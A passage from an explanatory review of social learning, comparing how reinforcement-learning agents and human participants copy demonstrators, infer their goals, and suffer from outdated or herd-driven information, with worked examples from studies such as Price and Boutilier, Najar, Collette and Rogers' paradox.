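Another part of the proposal is that a learner can combine what it gets from other people with what it already knows to build a model that no single person had. Each learner in the maze study has only one demonstrator, so the study does not test whether learners can combine several people's knowledge, but an older line of research does.

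### Using the demonstrator's movements as evidence

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011, first appeared in 2003), Price and Boutilier let the learner use the demonstrator's movements directly as evidence about the environment. The learner sees which state the demonstrator moves to, but not which action it takes, and can learn from a move without making it.

The learner counts how often the demonstrator goes from state s to each next state s′ and turns the counts into probabilities, D(s′ | s). It then estimates the value of each state:

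V(s) = R(s) + γ × max[ maxₐ Σ B(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), Σ D(s′ | s) × V(s′) ]

Both sums run over the possible next states. The first gives the expected value of the next state under each of the learner's own actions, and the learner takes the best of these. The second gives the expected value if the learner acted as the demonstrator does. If the learner has the same abilities as the demonstrator, it can do at least that well.

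Suppose the learner is next to a square worth 0.9, and all the other squares nearby are worth nothing. It has not tried any actions from its present square, so it assumes that each is equally likely to take it to any of nine squares. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward on its present square, each action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 / 9 = 0.09. But the learner has seen the demonstrator reach the valuable square nine times out of ten. Doing the same would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, so the learner now considers its present square worth visiting.

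The learner still has to find out which action the demonstrator used. It starts with the action whose known results most resemble the demonstrator's, and explores to correct any mistake.

The values in this calculation come from the learner's own reward function, R, which Price and Boutilier assume it knows in advance. The demonstrator can therefore be useful even if it has a different goal. In one experiment, the learner could reach its goal by a long, safe route or by a shortcut lined with squares that sent it back to the start. The demonstrator used the shortcut on its way to a different place. The learner first found the long route, then worked out from the demonstrator's movements that the shortcut was worth trying, and almost doubled the rate at which it reached its goal.

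In another experiment, neither of the two demonstrators travelled all the way from the learner's start to its goal. The learner used one demonstrator's movements in some parts of the maze and the other's in others, found the rest of the route by exploring, and learned much faster than it did alone. This is a simple example of the recombination that Uchiyama and colleagues describe.

The largest benefit came in a 25-by-25 maze with 286 obstacles, where the best route took 133 steps. A learner without a demonstrator needed about 200,000 steps to learn to reach the goal reliably, while one that watched a demonstrator needed about 20,000. Both learners used a planning method related to Dyna-Q, which concentrates updates on states whose values are likely to change most. The figures are averages over only ten runs, but the difference is large.

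The method requires a clear view of the demonstrator's state and assumes that the learner and demonstrator have equal abilities. If the demonstrator can make a move that the learner cannot, the learner may keep returning to a place that only looks valuable. Price and Boutilier add a test that lets the learner ignore the demonstrator's movements once it has enough evidence that it cannot reproduce them.

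Another test compares how reliable the two estimates are. In a grid with high rewards sealed inside obstacles, a learner without this test consistently got stuck nearby. It had never seen the demonstrator in those squares, so it kept its initial assumption that the demonstrator could move in any direction, including through the gaps at the corners. A learner with the test escaped because its own failed attempts eventually outweighed that assumption.

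### Learning to follow

The copiers in Keßler and colleagues' maze follow or shape because a programmer gave them a rule to do so. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a learner would discover how to use a demonstrator without such a rule. Their learner was a neural network that received a reward only for reaching a goal, and the demonstrator appeared in its observations as one more moving object.

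The goal was in one of the eight corners of a two-room environment, and the demonstrator always knew which. When the learner could see the whole environment, including the goal, it performed equally well with or without the demonstrator. When the goal was hidden, the learner learned to use the demonstrator's movements to find it and reached it in fewer steps than a learner on its own.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) helps to explain the difference. It argues that if a learner sees everything relevant to its reward and stores a separate value for each state, the demonstrator's behaviour gives it no further information about that reward. Reward alone therefore cannot teach it to copy. Keßler and colleagues' maze appears to meet these conditions, which suggests that its learners could not have invented their copying rules by trial and error. Their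 study shows what these rules can do once a learner has them, but doesn't explain where they come from.

When Borsa and colleagues limited the learner's view to the area around it, it learned to find the demonstrator, stay close and follow it to the goal. This worked even in a new environment with nine rooms. Without the demonstrator, though, the learner left its starting room only if it could already see a goal. It had travelled through this kind of environment many times but had not learned to find its own way, because following the demonstrator made that unnecessary.

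To remedy this, they hid the demonstrator more and more often during training, on 25 per cent of occasions at first, then 50, 75 and finally 100. The learner could then reach goals alone. The model-free biaser in Keßler and colleagues' maze instead kept its bias for ten episodes and then lost it all at once.

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) found that a demonstrator can be useless to a model-free learner that badly needs help. Their agents had to visit three identical-looking goals in a hidden order and lost 1.5 points for each goal they visited out of order. Model-free learners collected one point from the first goal and then stopped, whether or not they had skilled agents to watch.

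Ndousse and colleagues give the example of a learner that sees a skilled agent open a locked door. If the learner gets no reward in that episode, a standard model-free method gives it no signal for changing its policy. The researchers therefore also trained the learner's network to predict what it would see next. To predict well, the network had to learn how the environment worked and how the other agents moved, even when the learner received no reward.

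Most of the learners that made these predictions eventually outperformed the agents they watched. They waited while a skilled agent found the right order and bore the penalties for its mistakes, then followed it. This supports the idea that learning about the environment helps a learner benefit from a demonstrator, although these learners did not use their predictions to plan, as a Dyna-Q learner does. Training only with skilled agents also made them dependent on those agents. After switching to 75 per cent solo practice, one such learner performed better alone than learners that had always trained alone.

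*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the 2022 paper, describes agents trained to copy a human in real time in unfamiliar settings. In simulated 3D worlds, an agent follows a person through a series of coloured spheres and can repeat the path after the person has gone. The training includes periods when the demonstrator disappears. It also requires a memory, a built-in tendency to attend to the demonstrator, and a wide range of tasks that adjusts as the agent improves.

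Being near a skilled agent is not enough to ensure that a learner learns from it. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), learners did almost equally well whether they could see a skilled agent all the time, for the first 50 steps or not at all. An extra training signal like the one Ndousse and colleagues used gave no clear benefit. One possible reason is that agents in a large world often cannot see each other.

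### How cheap was the knowledge?

Keßler and colleagues present their copying rules as alternatives to mentalizing that need little computation, but the model-based biaser needs a good deal. To choose its next move, it calculates its distance to the demonstrator by value iteration, which takes the same repeated sweeps over the grid as planning a route to a reward. Because the demonstrator moves, the learner has to keep revising these distances.

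If each revision took 20,000 updates, the figure used earlier for planning in this grid, 400 moves would take 8 million updates, about 17 times as many as brute-force IRL needs for 24 candidate rewards. The real number could be much lower, because most episodes end early and the learner can start each calculation from the previous distances. Still, the learner with the best results in the first experiment has to do another kind of planning to avoid inferring the demonstrator's goals.

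The model-based shaper is better evidence that copying can pass on knowledge of the environment with little extra computation. Its transition model ends up about as close to the demonstrator's as the biaser's does, and the social part of its learning only adds bonuses. Its imagined steps require more computation, but the lone model-based learner takes such steps too.

Keßler and colleagues did not include an IRL learner, and they kept the walls the same in both halves of each simulation. A transition model should be particularly useful when the layout changes, for example when a new opening joins two parts of the maze that the learner already knows. They suggest testing such changes, as well as demonstrators who deliberately teach.

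The simulations also involved no people, so they show that a learner could acquire this knowledge without mentalizing, but not whether people do. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that people mentalize when they decide whom to watch. When people could observe an expert and a novice, a model that includes mentalizing closely matched how much they watched each, with correlations of 0.90 for the expert and 0.95 for the novice. These results concern the decision to watch, and someone who mentalizes at that stage could still learn the layout of a maze by following a demonstrator through it.

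## Do people copy or infer when they watch someone choose?

Najar and colleagues found that people raised their own values for the options a demonstrator chose, while Collette and colleagues found that people used a demonstrator's choices to infer something they could not see. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups used the term "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) for different models. Najar's group rejected a model it called IRL that is almost the same as one Collette's group tested as imitation and also rejected.

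### Telling strategies apart

Researchers can rarely tell from a single choice whether someone copied or inferred, because both strategies often lead to the same option. They therefore write each strategy as a model that assigns a probability to every choice a participant makes. They then adjust the model's parameters, such as its learning rate, to make the participant's choices as probable as possible. If one model gives three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives each of them 0.6, the sequence is 2.3 times as likely under the first model. Most comparisons also penalize a model for having more parameters.

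Researchers estimate what share of a group each model describes. They also calculate each model's exceedance probability, which is the probability that it describes more people than any other model. This probability can be close to 1 even if the model describes only half the group. Both measures compare only the models that researchers tested, so an untested model could describe people better.

### When people also earn their own rewards

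Participants in Najar and colleagues' experiments repeatedly chose between two symbols. The better symbol won a point 70 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second, and otherwise lost one. Between their own choices, participants saw which symbol another player picked, but not whether that player won or lost a point. They knew that each symbol had the same value for both players. They believed they were watching a real person, but a computer made the choices.

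The researchers had the unskilled demonstrator choose correctly 20 per cent of the time. They avoided 50 per cent because a player at that level would also keep switching symbols, and participants might have reacted to the switching. Everyone in the first experiment watched both demonstrators, while each person in the second watched only one. The third dataset came from an earlier study in which the chances of winning drifted over time and the demonstrations were recorded choices of real players.

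| Experiment | Demonstrator | Best model | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 24 people | Skilled | Value shaping | 90% |
| First, the same 24 people | Unskilled | Learning from own rewards only | 100% |
| Second, 22 people | Skilled | Value shaping | 100% |
| Second, 22 other people | Unskilled | Learning from own rewards only | 63% |
| Third, 302 people | More and less skilled | Value shaping | 53% |

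People mostly ignored the unskilled demonstrator, although a player who is wrong 80 per cent of the time is as informative as one who is right 80 per cent of the time. Some may have noticed this, since value shaping was also the best model for the unskilled demonstrator in the second experiment when Najar and colleagues allowed a demonstration to lower the learner's value for the chosen symbol. On average, however, people chose the better symbol 4 percentage points less often when they watched the unskilled demonstrator than when they played without demonstrations, and 5 points more often when they watched the skilled one.

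To test decision biasing directly, Najar and colleagues let participants make several choices in a row after a demonstration and measured how often the first and second choices matched it. If a demonstration biases only the next choice, the second should match less often than the first. They also simulated two versions of biasing, including one in which the effects of successive demonstrations build up, and neither reproduced how a demonstration's influence carried over in people.

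This test is evidence against biasing, but it barely distinguishes value shaping from inference, because a learner that infers the demonstrator's values also remembers them. Simulations of both models reproduced the persistence well, with value shaping slightly closer to the data. The main evidence against inference is therefore the models' overall fit to people's choices.

In the model that Najar and colleagues call inference, the learner keeps a running record of the demonstrator's choices, which is separate from the learner's own values and unaffected by its rewards. If the demonstrator favours A but A keeps losing the learner points, the record still favours A until the demonstrator starts choosing differently. Under value shaping, the losses would gradually undo the effect of the demonstrations.

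The term "model-based imitation" in Najar's paper can cause confusion because it refers to a model of the demonstrator, while "model-based" in reinforcement learning usually refers to a model of the environment. A learner that plans with a detailed map of a maze but only adds bonuses to the demonstrator's actions would count as model-based in the usual sense but model-free in Najar's.

Participants gave more weight to their own results than to demonstrations, even when the skilled demonstrator was right more often than they were. This may be an egocentric bias, but it may also be reasonable, because someone who sees only a choice cannot know whether it won a point. The design could also have increased the influence of demonstrations. After each one, participants had to select the same symbol as the demonstrator before they could continue, and selecting a symbol might itself have made it more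 attractive.

### How well does the agreement rule fit?

Najar and colleagues also tested their proposal that people copy more from a demonstrator who agrees with them. In the first experiment, value shaping with this rule beat ordinary value shaping, with an estimated share of 74 per cent and an exceedance probability of 0.99. The result was weaker in the second experiment, at 59 per cent and 0.90. In both experiments, the rule also reproduced the higher imitation rate for the skilled demonstrator.

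In the third experiment, the better demonstrator was right about 84 per cent of the time and the worse one about 60 per cent. People copied the better one more than the other only if they had been given the demonstrators' scores on an intelligence test. Najar and colleagues suggest that the difference in skill was too small to notice without the scores. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a learner prefers the better symbol 75 per cent of the time, independently of the demonstrator. In the first two experiments, that learner would agree with the better demonstrator 65 per cent of the time and the worse one 35 per cent. In the third, the figures would be 67 and 55 per cent, a difference less than half as large.

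### When the demonstrator has different tastes

Collette and colleagues designed a task in which copying could leave people with food they disliked. They scanned the brains of 50 participants and analysed data from 43. Each participant ranked ten foods, then watched computer-controlled agents choose between foods until they had learned each agent's tastes. One agent's tastes resembled the participant's and another's did not. Before going on, participants had to recall each agent's preferences and rate how similar they were to their own.

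Participants then watched the agent play three slot machines, which gave three foods in different proportions. The agent had to learn these proportions by playing. Participants saw 100 of its choices and made 50 of their own, each between two machines, but never saw which food came out. They knew they would receive food from one of their choices at the end, so they had a reason to choose well.

To infer exactly what the machines contained, the IRL model would have to account for every sequence of foods the agent might have received. Collette and colleagues considered this intractable, so they used an approximation. Each time the agent chooses a machine, the observer raises its estimate of how likely that machine is to give the agent's favourite food and lowers its estimate for the least favourite. It does the reverse for the machine the agent turned down.

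Suppose the agent likes chocolate best, then crisps, then nuts, and the observer first thinks that every machine gives each food a third of the time. The agent picks the left machine over the right. If the observer multiplies the left machine's probabilities of chocolate, crisps and nuts by 1.2, 1 and 0.8, they become 40, 33 and 27 per cent. With the multipliers reversed for the right machine, its probabilities become 27, 33 and 40 per cent. An observer who values nuts at 1, crisps at 0.8 and chocolate at 0 now values the left machine at 0.53 and the right at 0.67, and so prefers the one the agent rejected.

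The main alternative to IRL was an imitation model that learns which machines the agent tends to choose. The researchers added a parameter that lets the observer reverse the agent's preferences, so that the model could also account for learning from the dissimilar agent. IRL still fitted better for nearly every participant, with both the similar and the dissimilar agent. It also outperformed a model that learns the agent's ranking of the machines without considering the foods.

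Participants chose their own best machine about equally often whichever agent they watched, but with the dissimilar agent they chose the middle machine less often and the worst one more often. Simple inversion does not explain this pattern, because reversing a ranking swaps first and last place but leaves the middle where it was. The choices that best separated the models also involved the middle machine. A person might like the middle food almost as much as the favourite, or hardly more than the worst, and the IRL model could account for these differences.

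The IRL model may have done better partly because it could describe unusual tastes, and not only because people inferred what the machines contained. Collette and colleagues estimated the model's multipliers from each person's choices, and they acknowledge that these estimates can also reflect differences in how much people like the foods. An imitation model with an equally adjustable middle option would have been a harder test.

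The brain scans also suggest that participants kept track of the agent's point of view. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area researchers associate with thinking about other minds, rose with the chosen machine's value to the agent, even when the agent's tastes were the opposite of the participant's. Participants with a stronger relationship between the two also learned more successfully from the dissimilar agent (r = 0.39). A correlation cannot show, however, that this activity guided their choices.

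### One rule under several names

Collette and colleagues also tested a version of imitation that moves the value of the machine the agent chose towards 1 and the value of the other towards 0. Najar and colleagues' best version of inference does nearly the same, but moves the value of the rejected option towards −1. They describe it as equivalent to an approximate IRL algorithm from earlier work.

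If both models use the same learning rate for both options, they differ only in scale. A value of V in Collette's imitation model corresponds to 2V − 1 in Najar's inference model. With a learning rate of 0.1, one choice of A over B moves A from 0.5 to 0.55 and B from 0.5 to 0.45 in Collette's model. In Najar's model, it moves A from 0 to 0.1 and B from 0 to −0.1. The inverse temperature can make up for the difference in scale, so the two models can predict exactly the same choices.

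The complete models still differ, because Collette's can use separate learning rates and invert the agent's preferences, while Najar's combines the record with values learned from the learner's own rewards. But neither record contains a reward function that could explain the demonstrator's choices. Value shaping with the symmetric rule applies the same update to the learner's own values. In Collette's task, where participants received no rewards while learning, value shaping would be indistinguishable from Najar's version of inference.

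| Study | Name of the model | What the learner works out from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Najar and colleagues | Model-based imitation, or IRL | How strongly the demonstrator favours each symbol |
| Collette and colleagues | Imitation | How strongly the agent favours each machine |
| Collette and colleagues | IRL | Which foods each machine gives, with the agent's tastes already known |
| Levy and colleagues | Reinforcement learning imitation | How strongly the demonstrator favours each boat |
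| Levy and colleagues | Goal emulation | Which fish is valuable, with each boat's catch already known |

*Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ortmann, Dutt and Luhmann, 2024), summarising the engineering literature, describes conventional IRL as estimating an unknown reward function when nearly everything else about the task is known. Levy and colleagues' goal emulation comes closest to this. In Collette's task, the reward function was known. The models Najar tested included neither kind of inference, so the result does not show that people avoid either.

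### Switching between copying and emulation

One person may both copy and infer. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2020) reports a brain-imaging experiment and a pre-registered replication on how people decide between the two. In its account, people give more weight at any moment to the strategy that seems more reliable. They pursue the demonstrator's goal when the demonstrator's choices point clearly to one, and repeat those choices when no goal explains them well.

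Behaviour in both experiments supported the idea that people change how much they rely on each strategy. The researchers also found that activity in several brain areas tracked how reliable emulation was. These areas included the temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to reasoning about people's intentions. The researchers had not pre-registered the final form of the arbitration model, so the replication is stronger evidence that people use both strategies than that they switch between them by the model's exact rule.

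Levy and colleagues based their fishing game on this task. The three days of choices described earlier show how their emulator works:

| | Red fish | Green fish | Blue fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Boat B | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Boat C | 0% | 20% | 80% |

On the first day the demonstrator takes B over C. This rules out blue as the valuable fish, because C catches more blue fish than B. On the second day it takes A over C, which only makes sense if red is valuable. On the third it takes B over C again. If the observer allows a 20 per cent chance each day that the valuable fish has changed, it is 89 per cent sure that the valuable fish is red, so it chooses A over B. An imitator with a learning rate of 0.3 values B at 0.51 and A at 0.3, so it chooses B.

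Levy and colleagues compared seven models using a score in which lower is better. Emulation alone scored 15,102. Gradual imitation, which builds up values for the boats, scored 15,961, and imitation based only on the last choice scored 16,671. The best model scored 14,670 and combined emulation with imitation of the last choice, with about 64 per cent of the weight on emulation.

Levy and colleagues suggest that people sometimes repeated the demonstrator's last choice because they had lost concentration or could not make sense of its behaviour, so the remaining weight may not reflect a deliberate strategy of copying. The average of 62 per cent emulation on the test days also needs careful interpretation, because guessing would have produced 50 per cent. The median was higher, at 75 per cent, or six of the eight test days.

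The model fits also showed no effect of raising the reward tenfold. In a version of the best model with separate weights for low and high stakes, the emulation weights were 0.64 and 0.63. This version scored 14,795, worse than the simpler one.

### Choosing between observation and experience

In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied whether people rely more on what they observe or on the rewards they receive. They ran two online experiments, with 126 and 493 people. On each trial, participants watched another player choose one of two boxes and receive an orange or a blue token. The player knew which colour was more likely to earn points but was still learning which box gave it. Participants then chose a token for themselves and saw how many points they won.

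Participants could not copy the player's action, because the player chose between boxes and they chose between tokens. They had to work out which colour the player wanted, or at least notice which colour the chosen box tended to give. When the player's choice and their own last result pointed to different tokens, they followed the player in 51.5 per cent of choices in the first experiment and 49.3 per cent in the second. They followed the player more when the boxes had recently given consistent results, and less when their own rewards had been consistent.

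These averages hide large differences between people, who fell into five groups. One group adjusted the balance between experience and observation as the task went on, and another kept a fixed mixture. A third learned only from experience, a fourth only from observation, and the last did not seem to learn at all. A model that fits the whole sample best may therefore describe many of the people in it poorly.

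People in this study relied more on their own experience after winning more than 25 points, although Levy and colleagues cite it as evidence that the size of a reward does not affect the balance between individual and social learning. The variability of the rewards, rather than their size, had no detectable effect. The effect of size does not contradict Levy's finding about stakes. Winning a large reward gives a person a reason to repeat the choice, which is different from knowing in advance that the next choice could earn more.

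### Inferring a reward from consistency

An observer can learn something from the pattern of a demonstrator's choices even when the rewards are hidden and nobody explains the demonstrator's tastes. Ortmann and colleagues describe a model of this inference by Hawkins and colleagues (2023). In the model, an observer who sees someone repeat a choice infers that its reward is high, but if the person keeps trying different things, the observer infers that the rewards have been low. Hawkins and colleagues argue that people learn from their partners in this way.

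The pattern can distinguish inference from value shaping. Suppose a demonstrator chooses A, B, A and B, and the learner could also try a third option, C. Under the plain value-shaping rule with a learning rate of 0.2, A and B each rise to 0.36 while C stays at 0, so the learner avoids C. A learner that reads the alternation as a sign of disappointment will infer that A and B are poor and may try C. If the demonstrator chooses A four times in a row, both learners will favour A.

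This is a modest form of inference, because the observer only has to assume that people stay with rewarding options and doesn't need a map or a list of goals. Ortmann and colleagues call the model heuristic and propose a fuller one, in which the observer infers the rewards together with the demonstrator's learning rate and inverse temperature. In one of their examples, option A has given a reward of −10 and option B a reward of 10. The demonstrator tries A again, and the observer sees the choice but not the reward. When the demonstrator then returns to B, the model estimates that the hidden reward was about −9. They tested the model only in simulations, which show that an observer could make such inferences but not whether people do.

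### When tastes are related but not the same

Participants in Witt and colleagues' grid search could see everyone's results, so they did not need to infer rewards. Each grid had 121 squares, and each round allowed 14 choices. In the cover story, participants were scientists collecting different salts from the same oceans, so a good place for one salt was likely, but not certain, to be good for another. Participants also saw fully revealed example grids before the task began.

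In the first experiment, with 128 people and grids correlated at about 0.6, social generalization was the best model overall, with an exceedance probability of 0.98, but it was the best model for only 57 individuals, fewer than half. When 156 other people searched grids correlated at only 0.1, the best model was one that did not include social information, with a probability of 0.999. The instructions were the same, so participants did not use others' results simply because the researchers had mentioned them.

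People searched near a successful player without landing on the same square, which was one sign of generalization. As the other player's reward went from lowest to highest, the share of choices on that player's square rose by 4 percentage points, and the share on adjacent squares rose by 8. Value shaping predicts only the increase on the player's own square. Some of the increase on adjacent squares would occur even without social information, because the best squares tend to be in similar places on all four grids.

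A further experiment with 132 people therefore compared group rounds with solo rounds, in which participants could not see the others. In group rounds, the move towards adjacent squares was stronger and people earned more. Social generalization again fitted the group rounds best, with a probability of 0.94, while a model without social information best fitted the solo rounds.

People still used less social information than would have been best. Participants who used social generalization in the first experiment had an average social noise of 12.6, compared with about 3.2 in the evolutionary simulations. If a learner starts with an uncertainty of 1 and sees another player earn 1 on a square, its estimate for that square rises by 0.07 with a social noise of 12.6 and by 0.24 with a social noise of 3.2. Like Najar's participants, these people trusted their own experience more than social information.

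Witt and colleagues did not test a model that infers each person's preferences. They suggest that people who have already eaten at a restaurant may learn little more about it from knowing a friend's tastes. The results show that people can allow for different tastes without modelling anyone in detail, at least when they can see how others' choices turned out.

### Do a learner's own rewards decide the matter?

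Najar and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because people had different evidence. When demonstrations are the only evidence, people have to infer what the demonstrator wants. When they also receive their own rewards, demonstrations become a secondary source of evidence, and it is simpler to add them to the values people already have. Another possible explanation is that people infer what the demonstrator wants when they know that the demonstrator's preferences differ from their own.

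| Study | Own rewards while learning? | Same aims as the demonstrator? | What described people best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Value shaping, with a skilled demonstrator |
| Collette and colleagues | No | Similar for one agent, different for the other | Inferring what the machines gave |
| Levy and colleagues | Only a total after each block | Yes | Emulation, mixed with copying the last choice |
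| Charpentier, Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Different strategies in different people |
| Witt and colleagues, correlation 0.6 | Yes | Partly | Social generalization |
| Witt and colleagues, correlation 0.1 | Yes | Hardly | Ignoring others |

The first three studies fit the explanation based on participants' own rewards. Gradual imitation in Levy's game uses the same rule as symmetric value shaping, and it did worse than emulation when people had no immediate rewards. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and no experiment varied only whether participants received their own rewards.

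The 2024 study is harder to reconcile with it. Although participants received points of their own after every choice, about half of their conflicting choices still followed the other player's apparent goal, which they could not have learned from the player's action alone.

Differences in preferences do not by themselves explain whether people copy or infer. Collette's IRL model also outperformed the alternatives for the agent with similar tastes, and Levy's participants emulated a demonstrator who wanted the same fish as they did. Tastes did differ in Witt's experiments, but people could use the visible outcomes without inferring anyone's preferences.

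Najar and colleagues also suggest that people in earlier studies modelled the demonstrator because researchers had asked them to predict its behaviour. That explanation does not fit Collette's slot-machine task, where participants only watched and made their own choices. But they had just learned and recalled the agent's tastes, which may have encouraged them to keep those tastes in mind.

A simpler possibility is that people infer when copying cannot give them a usable answer. Copying always could in Najar's task, because both players had the same two symbols and the same chances of winning. Correctly inferring the skilled demonstrator's preference would have led to the same symbol as copying. In Levy's game the demonstrator often faced a different pair of boats, in the 2024 study the demonstrator chose boxes instead of tokens, and copying Collette's dissimilar agent led to the wrong food.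 The exception is Collette's similar agent, whom participants could have copied safely. Everyone in that experiment also watched the dissimilar agent, so some may have kept inferring out of habit, but those who met the similar agent first could not yet have picked up that habit from the dissimilar one.

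## When does copying mislead, and how can a copier protect itself?

Copying usually gives a learner an answer, but the answer can be wrong. The demonstrator may have learned in conditions that no longer hold, or may only be copying somebody else. It may also take steps that do nothing, be unskilled, or have a different goal from the learner.

### Advice that has gone out of date

Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) studied what happens to advice when conditions change between generations, in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*. They placed 1,093 people in 12 "microcultures", each with six generations of about 15 people. Participants read a message from someone in the previous generation, chose a bait 12 times in a fishing game, and could then edit the message for the next generation.

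Each bait caught one kind of fish 90 per cent of the time and another kind the other 10 per cent. One kind was always more valuable. In six of the microcultures, each bait mostly caught the same kind of fish in every generation. In the other six, the kind each bait mostly caught was switched between one generation and the next.

The researchers wrote the first messages, which recommended either the best bait or the best fish. After that, they were more likely to pass on a participant's message the better that person was at picking the right bait. Participants did not know this or that the baits could change. The market prices they saw for their fish did not help them tell which bait was better. Any difference between the two kinds of microculture should therefore come from the selection of messages, not from people planning for change.

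| Messages in the final generation | Stable world | Variable world |
|---|---|---|
| Named a bait | 95.5% | 79.8% |
| Named a fish | 23.6% | 78.7% |

As predicted, people in the variable world more often passed on what to aim for. But they also gave more bait advice than Roberts-Gaal and colleagues had expected. Of these bait messages, 68 per cent described which fish a bait caught rather than simply recommending a bait. The baits swapped before the reader received the message, so a description that was accurate when written was now wrong. Each participant had seen a stable world for all 12 choices, so they had no reason to leave the information out.

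In the stable world, the odds of choosing the right bait rose by about 8.5 per cent per generation, or roughly 50 per cent from the first generation to the last. In the variable world, they rose by about 3.3 per cent per generation, which could not be distinguished from no change. The margins of error overlap, so the experiment does not show that the stable microcultures improved faster.

Favouring successful advisers did not solve the problem. In the variable world, the bait that worked for the most successful people in one generation was wrong for the next, but advice about which fish to aim for stayed true. A reader who knew which fish to aim for, but had no idea which bait caught it, could be 90 per cent sure of the bait after a single catch. However, the participants were writing to each other, and someone who only watched would first have to work out which fish the demonstrator wanted.

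### Rogers' paradox

When many people copy, out-of-date behaviour can pass from one copier to another. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) uses a thought experiment to examine how this affects a population. Some members of an imaginary species learn the right behaviour for themselves, though the learning itself reduces their fitness, a measure of how well they survive and reproduce. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. Rogers compared the fitness of the two groups.

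Suppose everyone starts with a fitness of 10. The right behaviour adds 5 and the wrong one subtracts 5. Each generation has a 20 per cent chance of an upheaval, after which either of two behaviours is equally likely to be right. Learning individually lowers fitness by 2 but always finds the right behaviour, so an individual learner has a fitness of 10 + 5 − 2 = 13, whatever anyone else does.

The first copier in such a population copies an individual learner. There is an 80 per cent chance that nothing has changed, in which case the copied behaviour adds the full 5 to the copier's fitness. After an upheaval, it adds 0 on average. The copier's fitness is 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14, so natural selection makes copiers more common.

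As they do, a copier becomes more likely to copy another copier, whose information is older. If p is the proportion of copiers and u the chance of an upheaval, a copier's fitness is

10 + 5 × (1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)]

When 62.5 per cent of the population copies, the chance that a copier's behaviour comes from an individual learner one generation back, with no upheaval since, is 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. For two generations back it is 0.15, for three 0.075, and so on. These chances add up to 0.6, which gives a fitness of 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 13. If copiers become more common than this, they do worse than individual learners. At 90 per cent, their fitness is 11.4.

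The population therefore settles at 62.5 per cent copiers, with everyone at a fitness of 13. This is exactly the fitness they would have if nobody copied, even though selection has favoured copying at every step. The result became known as Rogers' paradox. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes copiers in such models as "information scroungers", because they get information with little effort from others who worked to find it.

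*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* attributes the paradox to information cascades, in which imitation amplifies people's random errors. Cascades are a real danger in groups, but they don't cause the paradox in Rogers' model, where individual learners make no errors and copiers fail only because their information is old.

Rogers still thought human culture was plainly useful, and he asked what his model had left out. His copiers do not seek out successful individuals or prefer behaviours that work. They never improve what they copy, and they copy regardless of how good the available information is.

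A copier can protect itself by checking whether the copied behaviour works. In *Critical Social Learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) extended the model to include imperfect learning. Their critical learner copies first, then turns to individual learning if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, this strategy outcompetes both pure copying and pure individual learning. Letting learners copy from different age groups, by contrast, does not resolve the paradox.

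Checking raises average fitness in the example above. Suppose everyone is a critical learner and can tell whether a behaviour works without losing any fitness. The previous generation all ended up with the right behaviour, and it is still right 90 per cent of the time, since half of all upheavals leave the same behaviour best. Learners have to learn individually only the other 10 per cent of the time, which lowers their fitness by 2. Average fitness is therefore 15 − 0.1 × 2 = 14.8, well above 13. The gain is smaller if a learner has to suffer some harm before noticing that a behaviour has failed.

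Another remedy is to copy the demonstrator's goal instead of its actions. Before the fishing experiment, *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms* (Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2023) simulated competition among three types in a population of 120. Individual learners received the largest penalty for learning, goal copiers a somewhat smaller one and action copiers none. As the environment changed more often, action copiers almost disappeared. When the penalty was 0.4 for individual learning and 0.3 for goal copying, goal copiers replaced them, and social learning remained common however often the environment changed.

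A goal copier can still copy the wrong goal. If an action copier repeats the last generation's action after a change and gets a bad outcome, a goal copier who is watching will take that outcome as the goal and reliably achieve it. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman also assumed that changes affect which action leads to which outcome, but never how good the outcomes are. If the valuable fish became worthless, goal copiers of this kind would have no protection. Belief-based social learning, in which learners adopt other people's beliefs, was also a disadvantage in the simulations of *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) under some combinations of the learners' capacity and the complexity of the environment.

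### Following the herd

Real individual learners make errors, and copying can make an error persist in a group. Combining many opinions improves accuracy when people form them independently. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 independent people is right 75 per cent of the time. If ten of them repeat the eleventh, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* points out that following the group therefore undermines the independence that makes the group accurate.

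How strongly a group herds depends on the two numbers in the majority-copying formula given earlier, the weight on the social policy and the exponent θ. Suppose 80 per cent of a large group chose A last time, but B is now better. From their own experience alone, each person would pick A only 10 per cent of the time.

| Weight on others' choices | θ | Share choosing A in the next round | Share choosing A in the long run |
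|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 37% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 73% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 90% | 91% |

With a high weight, the group takes six rounds to abandon A as the majority choice when θ = 1 and never abandons it when θ = 3, although every member privately prefers B. Small groups are less likely to get stuck, because two people out of three are more likely to try something else in the same round than six out of ten.

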